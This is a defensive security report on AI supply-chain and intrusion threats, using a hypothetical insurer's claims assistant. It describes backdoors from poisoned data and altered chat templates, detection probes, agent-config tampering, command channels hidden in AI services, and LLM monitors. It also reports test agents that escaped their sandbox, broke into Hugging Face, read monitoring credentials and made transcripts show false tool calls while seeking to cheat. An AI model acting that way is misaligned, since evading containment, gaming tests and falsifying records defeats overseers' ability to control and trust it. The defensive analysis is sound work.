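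An attacker may need very little poisoned data to create a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In their main experiment, 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 did not do so reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

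This experiment suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the data, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters. People had often assumed this requirement, which would make large models much harder to poison. But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and easy to notice. The result doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a model to approve false claims, or that the backdoor would survive all of a commercial model's later training. The attacker must also get the documents into the training data.

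Removing suspicious training data helps a company that trains its own model. A company that downloads a finished model rarely has the data, so it has to check the model itself for backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that does this. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of its training text, then looks for phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's internal activity and output. The person running the scan doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and described the false-positive rate as low. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, so it is less suited to a backdoor that makes the model write subtly insecure code. It also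 needs the model's weights, so it can't scan models available only as an online service.

Another method monitors the model while it runs. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to recognise when a backdoor was about to take effect. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, was above 99%. However, the researchers had built the backdoors themselves, and backdoors made in another way may not leave such a clear signal. AUROC also isn't a false-alarm rate, which depends on where the company sets the threshold. Neither detector has been tested against an attacker who designed a backdoor to avoid it, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model from an unknown publisher is safe.

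### Altered prompt templates

An attacker can create a similar effect by editing the prompt template that comes with a model. The template is a small program, and the GGUF files from which many people run open models package it with the weights. Often the original developer publishes a full-size model, and volunteers then make the compressed GGUF versions that people download. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, from more than 2,500 accounts, and the owner of any of those accounts could have altered a template.

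Pillar Security described the attack in July 2025 in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), and *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a version of it in February 2026. MITRE added an entry for it to ATLAS on 31 July 2026, Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), and labels it "demonstrated". It is another concealment technique that MITRE lists outside Defence Evasion.

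The most detailed tests come from Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They altered the templates of eighteen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. When a user's message contained a particular ordinary phrase, the template added a hidden instruction to give wrong but plausible answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%. Unless both the phrase and the altered template were present, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when his father had actually wanted him to become a priest.

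Fogel and colleagues then tested agents on AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks described earlier. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases for two of the models and 19% for the third. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%. The third model often reached the length limit before finishing its reasoning, so its lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it was safer. Marking outside content as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction arrived with the system's own instructions. On another benchmark, a warning in the prompt cut the attack's success rate for one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its normal tasks.

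These results show that filters on incoming text don't stop the attack. They provide less evidence about controls on what an agent does, which Fogel and colleagues did not test. In one of their demonstrations, a shopping agent sent a customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four runs that reached the checkout. A rule limiting which websites the agent could contact would probably have blocked this, whatever the template contained.

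An altered template passed all of Hugging Face's scans, which look for malware, unsafe code and flaws in model formats. The template was plain text and did nothing that a normal template couldn't do. Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models, had not committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues published their paper.

A company can still find the change by comparing the template with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical at scale because many people alter templates for good reasons, but engineers at an insurer with two or three models can read each difference. Registries may be able to check templates too. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 repositories in April 2026, so reviewers could examine each template once and then concentrate on new ones. Fogel and colleagues also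 propose scanning for suspicious combinations of commands. Their rules would have caught both of the altered files they considered, but an attacker who knew the rules could disguise the commands.

### Unchanged files and safe files

Some mitigations prove that a file is unchanged, while others provide evidence about whether it is safe. A company that confuses the two may trust a malicious file because it is unchanged.

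A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different value. A company can pin an artefact by recording its exact version and checksum and refusing anything else (AML.M0014). Pinning would have protected a company already using version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp, but one that first installed the tool on 18 September would have pinned the malicious version, and the checksum would have matched at every installation. Pinning also blocks security fixes, so someone has to review updates and change the pinned version.

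A signature (AML.M0013) adds proof that the holder of a particular key approved the file. It protects against anyone who alters the file later, including someone who breaks into the registry, which the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face made a more plausible risk. *nullifAI*, an entry in the catalogue of supply-chain attacks kept by the open-source foundation CNCF, says the malicious Hugging Face models exploited "Trust and Signing". But if the uploader had signed them, the signatures would have been valid, so signing helps only if the company also decides whose signatures to accept. For a compressed model, the signature should come with provenance, a verifiable record of the original model and what the publisher did to it. Fogel and colleagues report that GGUF files are passed on without signatures or provenance.

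A bill of materials (AML.M0023) lists the models, datasets, tools and other components in a system. When a component turns out to be malicious, the company can use the list to find which machines to clean, though the list doesn't detect malicious components itself. Companies needed this information after the postmark-mcp developer deleted the package, because installed copies kept working. Koi observes that MCP servers often appear in no inventory because developers install them without telling the security team. The list should also include templates and tool descriptions.

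Other controls deal with harmful contents directly. A format such as safetensors stores weights as plain numbers and can't run code when loaded. This removes the danger of pickle files, with few drawbacks for most models. But safetensors can store poisoned weights as easily as good ones, and a malicious template can still arrive in a separate file alongside the weights.

If a company can't avoid pickle, it can restrict what the loading program may do (AML.M0011). Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default allowed only an approved set of functions when loading a model. An approved list is safer than Picklescan's list of forbidden functions because it blocks unfamiliar functions too. Still, in April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw in versions before 2.6, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file run code even with the restriction on.

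The company should therefore open and scan new files on an isolated machine with no passwords or internet access (AML.M0016). McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, also recommends scanning again before deployment, in case someone has altered the model in storage. Isolation limits the damage from code that runs on loading, but opening a file there may not reveal code that waits for a later event or recognises the test environment, as some of the malware described earlier does.

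Testing for backdoors (AML.M0008) is more useful if the inputs resemble the insurer's real work. Fogel and colleagues explain that an attacker may choose a trigger phrase that the intended victims will use anyway, so the insurer should test with real wording from claims handlers. If it has a trusted copy of the original model, it can give the same inputs to that copy and the model being tested, then examine large differences in their answers. Some differences will be harmless, because compression changes a model's answers slightly.

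The table shows how far each control would have helped with the attacks in this section.

| Control | Malicious Hugging Face models | postmark-mcp | Altered template | Poisoned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and checksum | No | Yes, for existing users of earlier versions | Only for existing users of a clean file | Only for existing users of a clean file |
| Signature from a maker the company trusts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the maker's template was clean | Only if the poisoning came after signing |
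| Bill of materials | Clean-up only | Clean-up only | Clean-up only | Clean-up only |
| Format that cannot run code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Restricted loading | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scan on an isolated machine | Probably | Only if testers inspected the outgoing mail | Only if someone read the template | No |
| Backdoor test | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Poisoned weights are the hardest problem for a company that downloads models, because it can't read the weights as it can read a template or a tool's code. Choosing a maker with a reputation to lose lowers the risk, though even an honest maker may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The insurer can limit the harm by not letting the model approve payments alone. To limit the email tool, the insurer can set its own mail server to reject recipients that the claims system did not request. This would have stopped the copies to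 phanpak even if every check before installation had failed.

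## How intruders conceal changes and traffic after gaining a foothold

Checks on downloaded models and tools do little against an intruder who already holds a staff account, a login token or control of an agent. For example, an intruder who steals a session cookie from a support worker at the insurer looks like a member of staff to the insurer's systems. MITRE notes that such cookies may stay valid for long periods and can bypass some multi-factor login checks, because the worker has already passed them.

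An outsider can only give the claims assistant text or files and hope that it acts on them, but an intruder using a stolen account with the right permissions can rewrite the assistant's standing instructions, turn off the approval step on payments, or delete the messages that show what happened. The insurer would normally use those controls and records to find an intruder, so it needs a second record that the stolen account can't alter.

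| What the intruder changes | What the insurer can no longer rely on | Independent record that would show the change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The rules the agent is supposed to follow | An approved copy, compared with the prompt in use |
| Knowledge sources | The documents behind the agent's answers | The approved list of sources, compared with the stores the agent actually reads |
| Tool settings | The limits and destination of each tool call | The receiving system's records, such as the mail server's list of recipients |
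| Approval requirements | The rule that a manager sees every large payment | Bank payments, compared with the approvals managers gave |
| Chat history | The user's copy of the conversation | The AI provider's own record of requests |
| Security software | Its alerts, and its report that it is running | Traffic records from network equipment |

### Changed agent settings

The first four rows of the table are forms of Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081). These changes can mislead an investigator even when the agent's logs are complete and accurate. If an intruder adds a line to the system prompt telling the claims assistant to accept a certain repairer's invoices, the logs will show an agent following its instructions, so the investigator also needs to know that the instructions recently changed.

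In February 2026 the security company DepthFirst demonstrated an attack on the agent platform OpenClaw. When a user clicked a malicious link, a script in the browser stole the token for OpenClaw's control interface. According to MITRE, the script then used the token to turn off user confirmation and move the agent out of its container, an isolated environment, so that commands ran directly on the user's computer. Both protections failed because they were settings that the same token could change. The user would have received no confirmation request, just as when an agent does nothing that needs confirming.

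### Edited chat histories

In a 2025 exercise called AIKatz, researchers at Lumia Security extracted login tokens from the memory of the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker with a token could read the victim's conversations, add messages that changed later answers, and then edit the history, a technique ATLAS lists as Manipulate User LLM Chat History (AML.T0092). MITRE notes that chat apps often load the history only once, when the user opens a conversation. The user may therefore get a strange answer without seeing the message that caused it.

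An export from the user's account is weak evidence after such an attack, because the intruder could have edited it. The provider's request records are better, if the provider keeps them and will share them. A company that sends its staff's chats through its own gateway can also compare the gateway's records with the provider's. Requests made elsewhere with a stolen token would bypass the gateway and appear only in the provider's records.

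None of the three providers treated AIKatz as a flaw in its own product. Anthropic closed the report because the attacker must already have access to the computer, OpenAI said any fix was up to Microsoft, and Microsoft said the attack did not bypass a security boundary. Anthropic's reason is fair, but it means companies have to protect the computers on which their staff use these apps.

### Flaws in security software

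If an intruder exploits a flaw in a scanner to disable it (Exploitation for Defense Evasion, AML.T0107), the lack of alerts may go unnoticed, because a working scanner also produces none when it detects no threats. Another machine can monitor the scanner for regular status messages, but an intruder who controls the scanner's software may be able to keep sending them. A better check is to scan a harmless test file that should trigger an alert.

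MITRE recommends vulnerability scanning against this technique. Scanning finds known flaws for the company to patch, but it won't find unpublished ones. Security features can also have gaps in coverage. In 2026, Microsoft researchers examined a tool that runs Anthropic's Claude Code agent on software projects. The tool ran shell commands in a sandbox but left the agent's file-reading function outside it, so an injected prompt could make the agent read a secret access key. Anthropic fixed the problem within a week of the report. A threat model that includes a sandbox should therefore list which of the agent's tools run inside it.

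### Command traffic in ordinary use of AI services

Malware usually needs instructions from its operator, and a connection to an unfamiliar server can expose it. Attackers have long hidden such traffic in legitimate services, including Gmail, Dropbox and Notion, according to Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026). AI services are now useful for this too, because companies often allow connections to them by default and seldom examine the traffic. ATLAS lists three such techniques, which differ in how defenders can stop them.

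| Technique | What carries the commands | MITRE's label | What would cut the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Service API (AML.T0096) | Data sent through an AI provider's programming interface | Realised | The provider disables the attacker's key and account |
| AI Agent (AML.T0108) | The victim's own agent and its tools | Demonstrated | The victim stops the agent and restores its settings and memory |
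| AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114) | A public assistant that fetches web pages | Demonstrated | The company blocks the assistant, or the provider stops it fetching the attacker's page |

### SesameOp

In July 2025 Microsoft's incident response team investigated an espionage case in which the attackers had been present for several months. *SesameOp* (2025), which Microsoft published that November, describes a backdoor the team found during the investigation. Microsoft gives no installation date, so the backdoor may have been running for only part of those months.

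The SesameOp backdoor received commands and returned results through an OpenAI account. It used OpenAI's Assistants API, which lets programmers build custom assistants and store messages for them. The backdoor checked the account's list of assistants, where a word in an assistant's description indicated whether to wait or collect a command. It ran each command on the victim's computer and left the result in the account as another message. Compression and encryption hid the contents of both commands and results. The backdoor also deleted each command from the account after collecting it, which would have left investigators less to find there.

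OpenAI's review found that the account had made a limited number of API calls and had not used any models. A company that monitored AI use only by filtering prompts and answers or reading conversations would therefore have missed the channel.

The investigators found the SesameOp backdoor through evidence on the victim's computers, not through its traffic to OpenAI. They had first found web shells, which are hidden programs on a server that run an intruder's commands. Malicious processes were relaying the commands through Visual Studio programming tools that the attackers had set up to load harmful code libraries. The investigators then searched for other Visual Studio tools loading unusual libraries and found files that led them to SesameOp.

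Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an API key and an account that the attackers had probably used. This would have stopped the attackers from communicating through OpenAI's API, but the victim still had to remove the web shells and malicious libraries. Microsoft also published a search that lists the programs on a company's computers that connect to OpenAI's API, with the number of devices and days for each. A programming tool that contacted OpenAI every day would stand out in the insurer's claims department, but perhaps not among software developers who use AI assistants all the time.

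Microsoft's other advice is mostly general. It recommends restricting outbound connections at the firewall and proxy, turning on tamper protection in its security software, and letting its endpoint monitoring block malicious files that the main antivirus product misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor* reported that OpenAI expected to replace the Assistants API with another interface in August 2026. Ending the old interface would break the backdoor that Microsoft analysed, but attackers could use almost any trusted service that stores data for an account holder. Security teams should therefore keep running the search and add the other AI providers to it.

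### Agents and web assistants as relays

MITRE added AI Agent to ATLAS in January 2026 and AI Service Web Interface in June. Researchers have made both work, but neither has the "realised" label.

An agent is a convenient relay for intruders because it may already have permission to fetch web pages and run commands, as in the earlier OpenClaw demonstration with planted instructions. The attack's network traffic comes from an approved program, so a tool call that doesn't match any user request is better evidence than the traffic.

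Restarting the agent won't remove instructions planted in its settings or saved memory. In Memory Hardening (AML.M0031), MITRE advises recording the source of every memory update and keeping earlier versions that are known to be good. The insurer could then restore the agent's memory from before the attack, but it would lose any useful information saved since.

Check Point Research tested the web technique on Grok and Microsoft Copilot. Its program opened the assistant's website in a hidden browser window and asked the assistant to summarize a page the researchers controlled. The assistant's request for the page carried data out, and its summary brought a command back. The assistants' safeguards sometimes blocked obviously sensitive data, but encrypted data got through. In the company's network traffic, the computer appeared to be contacting only Grok or Copilot.

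Neither assistant required a login, so there was no key or account to disable, which makes the channel harder to shut down than SesameOp's. But the provider receives both the prompt and the page's address, so it has a much better chance than the victim of spotting the abuse. Check Point Research asks providers to require logins for web fetching and to give companies more control over which sites the assistants contact. It reported its findings to Microsoft and xAI, which makes Grok, so the assistants may no longer behave as they did in the test.

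### Limiting privileges and access

Least privilege means giving an account or agent only the permissions its task requires. MITRE recommends narrow roles for an agent that serves many people (AML.M0026). An agent that acts for one user should never have permissions that the user lacks, and it should be retired when it is no longer needed (AML.M0027). Tools shared by several agents should apply the calling agent's restrictions (AML.M0028).

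If a claims handler may approve payments of up to £500, the assistant should have the same limit when working for that handler. An intruder using the handler's account then couldn't approve a £5,000 claim. They could still approve ten claims of £499, so the payment system also needs a limit on the daily total. Restricting access in this way, known as least privilege, reduces the damage but doesn't help detect the intruder. It also takes work to maintain, because when a tight permission blocks a legitimate task, the quickest fix is often to grant far more access than the task needs.

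Access control on stored models and data (AML.M0005) would keep a stolen support account from replacing a model, changing training data or reading stored system prompts. For models in production, MITRE recommends requiring users to log in and monitoring their queries (AML.M0019). Both measures cost less than making a model more robust, and they should be among the first a company adopts.

Access controls often fail because somebody has set them up badly. In January 2026 a security researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the public internet. Some had no login, and he showed that a badly configured proxy server could let people bypass the login on others. In 2020 the facial recognition company Clearview AI protected its code repository with a password but let anyone register an account. The repository contained working credentials and the keys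 to storage holding 70,000 video samples. A company can find mistakes like these more reliably by testing what a new or junior account can reach than by reading the access policy.

### Short-lived credentials

A stolen token is more useful the longer it remains valid. The configuration files that O'Reilly reached contained keys and login details for AI and messaging services. Anyone who copied these credentials could have used them until they expired or the owner cancelled them.

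Expiry helps less against a fast attack. DepthFirst's script ran in milliseconds, so a token valid for five minutes would have worked as well as a permanent one. Any setting the intruder changes also stays changed after the token expires. An intruder who remains on the computer, as AIKatz assumes, may be able to take each new token as it arrives. The insurer therefore needs a way to cancel tokens immediately and a list of the changes made with each one. But if tokens must be renewed often, a long task may stop halfway when its token expires, and an outage of the renewal service can stop every agent.

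### Configuration that the agent cannot change

Version control software keeps every version of a file and records who changed it and when. The insurer can store the assistant's system prompt, tool list and approval rules this way and require a second person to approve each change. A separate program then installs the approved version, which the assistant can only read. The same program can regularly compare the settings in use with the approved ones and restore any that differ.

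This arrangement addresses the weakness in the OpenClaw demonstration, where one token could remove both protections, but it slows urgent changes. Some agents also save users' preferences in their settings, so engineers have to separate harmless preferences, such as the language of replies, from the settings that affect security.

Version control records a malicious change but doesn't stop it by itself. MITRE describes how, on 13 July 2025, someone used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The code was meant to launch an agent that would delete users' files and cloud resources without asking for confirmation. It went out in an official release on 17 July, and Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July, ten days after the repository recorded the change. Amazon said that a syntax error prevented the code from running.

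A reviewer may also be unable to see what changed. In March 2025 Pillar Security showed that invisible characters could hide instructions in the rules files that configure coding assistants. GitHub later added a warning for files with hidden text. The insurer should scan files for these characters automatically before a person reviews them, because careful reading won't find the characters.

### Outbound network limits

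The claims assistant needs to connect only to the policy store, the payment system, the mail server and its model provider, so the network can block all other connections. The insurer can also specify which programs may contact an AI provider. If it allowed only its gateway to do so, a backdoor like SesameOp in a programming tool would fail to connect, and the attempt would leave a record.

These limits are weaker when a permitted service can contact other sites. A company whose staff use Copilot can't block it to prevent the relay that Check Point Research demonstrated, but it can block servers that don't need AI websites from reaching them. It can also look for signs of automated use, such as requests at regular intervals through the night.

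Limiting which sites an agent can reach is usually safer than limiting how it forms a web address. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building addresses that contained private data. According to MITRE, researchers at Radware got round this by giving ChatGPT ready-made addresses and using its choice of address to convey the data. A short list of approved sites would have blocked these addresses however the agent obtained them. Such a list is impractical for an agent that researches the open web, so the insurer should run that kind of agent separately and keep customer data away from it.

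### Human approval in a separate system

An approval step offers little protection if the assistant can turn it off. The insurer can put the step in its payment system, which would hold a large payment until a manager approved it under their own login. An intruder who controlled the assistant could request the payment, but to get it approved they would also have to compromise the manager's account or deceive the manager.

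The manager may be easy to deceive if the approval screen shows only the agent's summary. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a request labelled "Update customer record" that conceals a direct change to a live database. When several agents share a task, each may show its own steps without any screen showing the whole sequence. The payment system should therefore take the amount, payee and account number from its own records and flag new accounts.

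Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attacker could submit a dangerous request on a Friday and have it go through before anyone returned on Monday. Refusing unanswered requests is safer, but it delays some genuine payments.

Requiring user approval can work when the request is clear. In a 2025 demonstration against the coding assistant Cursor, a malicious web page made the agent try to steal credentials, but Cursor asked the user before running the command. MITRE says only that this potentially mitigated the attack, since a user might have clicked "yes".

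That becomes more likely as requests multiply. Nguyen and colleagues call this "approval fatigue" and add that an attacker could wait for a busy period to submit a harmful request. They list it as a threat but do not measure how often it happens, so a company can't use their work to determine how many requests its staff can handle. A company can estimate a rough limit from review time. At two minutes each, 200 requests a day would take a manager 6 hours and 40 minutes, while 15 would take half an hour.

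MITRE accepts that approvals slow work down and recommends matching them to the possible harm, with little oversight of minor repetitive tasks and several approvers for the most serious ones (AML.M0029). Extra approvers help less if each assumes that another has checked the details. The insurer can measure this by occasionally adding harmless test requests that managers should refuse, such as a payment to an unregistered repairer, and counting how many they approve.

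## Logging and detecting attacks inside a machine-learning system

Managers will sometimes approve a fraudulent payment, however well the insurer designs the approval screen. Whether anyone discovers the fraud depends on what the insurer recorded and whether somebody examines those records. An investigation may start weeks later, after the documents and settings behind the payment have changed.

### What to record

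ATLAS lists logging as the mitigation AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024). For the claims assistant, an investigator would need these records.

| Record | What it should include | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text that the model received | Whether a hidden instruction reached the model |
| Retrieved documents | Name, version, checksum, author and route into the store | Which document contained the instruction, and who could have written it |
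| Model and configuration | Checksums of the weights, template, system prompt, tool list and approval rules | Whether somebody had changed the assistant |
| Tool calls | The tool, its complete arguments, the result and any approval | What the assistant did, whatever it told the user |
| Identity | The user, agent, session and credential | Whose permissions the request used |
| Output | The answer, its citations and the verdict of each filter | What the user saw, and what the filters blocked |
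| Changes to data and registries | Who made the change, when, and the old and new versions | When a poisoned document or model arrived |

The insurer should record the prompt after the template has assembled it, because an altered template can add an instruction that the customer never typed. It should also record each document's version, since an intruder may edit or delete a document after using it in an attack. Many of these records may already exist for the training pipeline. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes version control and experiment tracking as ways to document changes to data, features, settings and code. Teams adopt them to reproduce results, but the same history can show when somebody relabelled the training examples.

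Every record connected with a request should carry that request's number, so that an investigator can trace a payment back to a prompt. Each action also needs its own timestamp. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated their behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR had to estimate when each action happened, then check its method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

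### Keeping the records intact

Append-only storage accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones before a set date. It should be outside the monitored system, in an account that neither the assistant nor the engineers who run it can control. The assistant's machines need permission to send records there, but not to read or alter them.

A chain of checksums makes later tampering visible. If rₙ is the latest record and H is the checksum function, the storage system calculates

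hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Each value depends on every earlier record, so changing one record changes all the values after it. An intruder who controls the storage could recalculate the whole chain, so the insurer should regularly copy the latest value to a separate system.

The chain protects a record only after it arrives. METR found that the OpenAI agents had found a way to make a transcript show one tool call while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. Those METR identified were small tests and easy to recognise, but it could not rule out subtler cases. In its August incident report, OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders or monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless those monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received. An append-only store would have preserved the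 false entries, so the insurer also needs the payment system's own record of each transfer.

Monitoring systems need separate credentials. OpenAI says that on 19 July its agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. Missing records can be as important as altered ones. Most of METR's transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset. Numbering records in sequence and raising an alert when they stop would expose such gaps, though ordinary crashes would also trigger the alert.

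### Privacy and cost

The claims assistant's prompts contain medical details, addresses and bank account numbers. A complete log is therefore a second copy of the insurer's most sensitive data and an attractive target for attackers. European data protection law also requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it.

If the insurer deletes full prompts after 30 days and keeps only checksums, identities and tool calls, it could destroy the evidence of how an intruder got in. The attackers behind SesameOp had been present for several months before Microsoft investigated. A checksum can confirm that a document found elsewhere is the one the model read, but nobody can recover the text from it. A better compromise is to keep the whole conversation for longer whenever it leads to a payment or a change in settings, although the insurer would still lose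 the text of attacks that led to neither. It can encrypt the conversations it keeps and require two people to approve access to them.

Storage usually costs less than analysis. A million requests a day, at 20 kilobytes each, would take up about 7.3 terabytes a year. Agents' transcripts can be much longer, and METR used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits to analyse its 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. Keeping a random 1% of requests would be cheaper, but if 100 requests were malicious, the sample would contain one of them on average.

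### What official guidance requires

Official guidance tells companies to keep logs but mostly lets them decide what to record. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, its American counterpart CISA and other agencies, tells companies to monitor and log inputs such as prompts, subject to privacy requirements. The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says operators must log "system and user actions". Neither wording makes clear whether a company must keep the text of retrieved documents or the arguments of a tool call.

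The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Once its high-risk rules apply, these systems must be able to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 12 lists the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks, but specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't mention protecting logs from alteration. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling claims, so the claims assistant might not be covered. Even if the insurer complies with the Act, its logs might not be enough for an investigation.

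### Methods of detection

Security teams can search these records for several kinds of evidence.

| Method | Signal | Typical delay | Ordinary change that causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query patterns | Many similar requests, or rewording after each refusal | Minutes for a burst, weeks for a patient attacker | A garage submits a month's invoices at once |
| Agent behaviour | A tool call, destination or order of steps that doesn't fit the request | Seconds before a call, or hours in a later review | A new tool or model version |
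| Data drift | A shift in inputs, answers or decisions | Days or weeks | A storm brings in unusual claims |
| Decoys | Use of a record or credential that nobody needs | Seconds after use, but the attacker may never use it | A backup program or search index reads it |

Query monitoring would be a suitable defence against a group like Storm-2139, but it has the same weaknesses as query limits, because attackers can rotate accounts or practise on a copy of the model.

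For agents, the monitor can be another language model that reads the transcript and judges whether the actions fit the task. In *SHADE-Arena*, Kutasov and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on agents that did an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with more than 0.99 for Anthropic's backdoor classifier. That monitor is useful for deciding which transcripts to read first, but it is not accurate enough to block payments automatically.

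Monitors can catch more misbehaviour if they also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before acting. Baker and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a monitor with access to the reasoning caught 95% of certain kinds of cheating on programming tasks, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. However, they found that penalising bad thoughts during training could teach a model to hide them. The insurer should monitor the reasoning where its provider makes it available, but still check every payment against independent records.

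To detect drift, a team compares recent data with a reference period. A common measure is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the recent share in category i and bᵢ is the earlier share. Suppose the assistant used to approve 70% of claims, refuse 20% and refer 10% to a person, and the shares are now 78%, 14% and 8%. The PSI is about 0.03. Many teams treat anything below 0.1 as stable, so this change would raise no alarm, even though the assistant would be approving 80 more claims in every thousand. A lower threshold would catch it, along with many harmless seasonal changes. Even then, drift monitoring would almost certainly miss a backdoor that affects one claim in 100,000.

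Drift alerts may also go to the wrong people. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the categories of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which list data drift under performance, not security. A data scientist who sees drift as a performance problem may retrain the model on the recent data, which is what someone poisoning that data would want.

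A decoy might be a fictitious customer, an unused password or a payment tool that no real task requires. Its main advantage is that legitimate users have no reason to touch it, provided the insurer puts it in a suitable place. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024, updated in 2025) describes a decoy server on the public internet that recorded more than 8 million hacking attempts in about three months, only eight of which appeared to come from AI agents. A decoy inside the network would attract far less irrelevant traffic. A fake document in the retrieval store is a poor choice because the assistant may fetch it while answering a legitimate question, but a fake password in a restricted folder should stay unused.

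Security teams can also search for indicators of compromise (known traces of earlier attacks), such as the checksum of a malicious model. Public collections for AI are still limited. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerability entries and 10 reports on AVID's website. The larger AI Incident Database had 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, but most of its reports contain only basic details. These collections are more useful for planning than for automatic detection.

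### Why most alerts are false

The prompt filter in the earlier example blocked about ten harmless messages for every attack it caught, and the ratio gets worse as attacks become rarer. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests. It therefore produces

0.95 × 100 = 95 true alerts

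0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000 false alerts

Only 95 of about 5,095 daily alerts, or 1.9%, are real. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about 170 hours a day, the work of 21 people. Catching every attack would add only five true alerts, so the team should concentrate on reducing false ones.

One option is to require a second signal. Suppose another detector catches 90% of attacks, flags 1% of harmless requests and errs independently of the first. The table compares this with monitoring only sensitive actions, on the assumption that 10,000 requests a day lead to a payment or a change in settings and that 40 of them are malicious.

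| Arrangement | Attacks flagged | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector on every request | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree | About 86 | About 50 | 63% |
| Two detectors, when the second repeats a fifth of the first one's false alerts | About 86 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| One detector on sensitive actions only | 38 | About 50 | 43% |

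The second detector helps far less if the same harmless events trigger both. For example, a new product may produce both unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar tool calls. The insurer should therefore combine signals from different sources, such as a prompt filter and the payment system. Requiring both detectors to agree also misses about nine more attacks. Monitoring only sensitive actions misses 60, which is acceptable only if the unmonitored requests can do little harm or if something else limits them.

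Grouping alerts by account can work even better. Suppose the 100 malicious requests come from five accounts that make 20 each, and about 100,000 honest accounts make 10 each. If the team investigates every account with at least three alerts in a day, it would almost certainly find all five malicious accounts, and only one or two honest accounts would reach three alerts by chance. In practice, more honest accounts would reach that threshold, because a customer who writes unusually may trigger the detector every time. An attacker with 100 accounts could avoid the rule by making one request from each.

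### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The intrusion that METR investigated began during tests of OpenAI models' hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment, but some escaped and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How the defenders responded |
|---|---|---|
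| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool detected scanning inside its research network | Staff traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of a shared server | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Agents in new tests reached the public internet | OpenAI did not stop the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion |
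| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's tool detected unusual use of internal identities | Staff investigated, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The companies compared records, and OpenAI stopped the tests |
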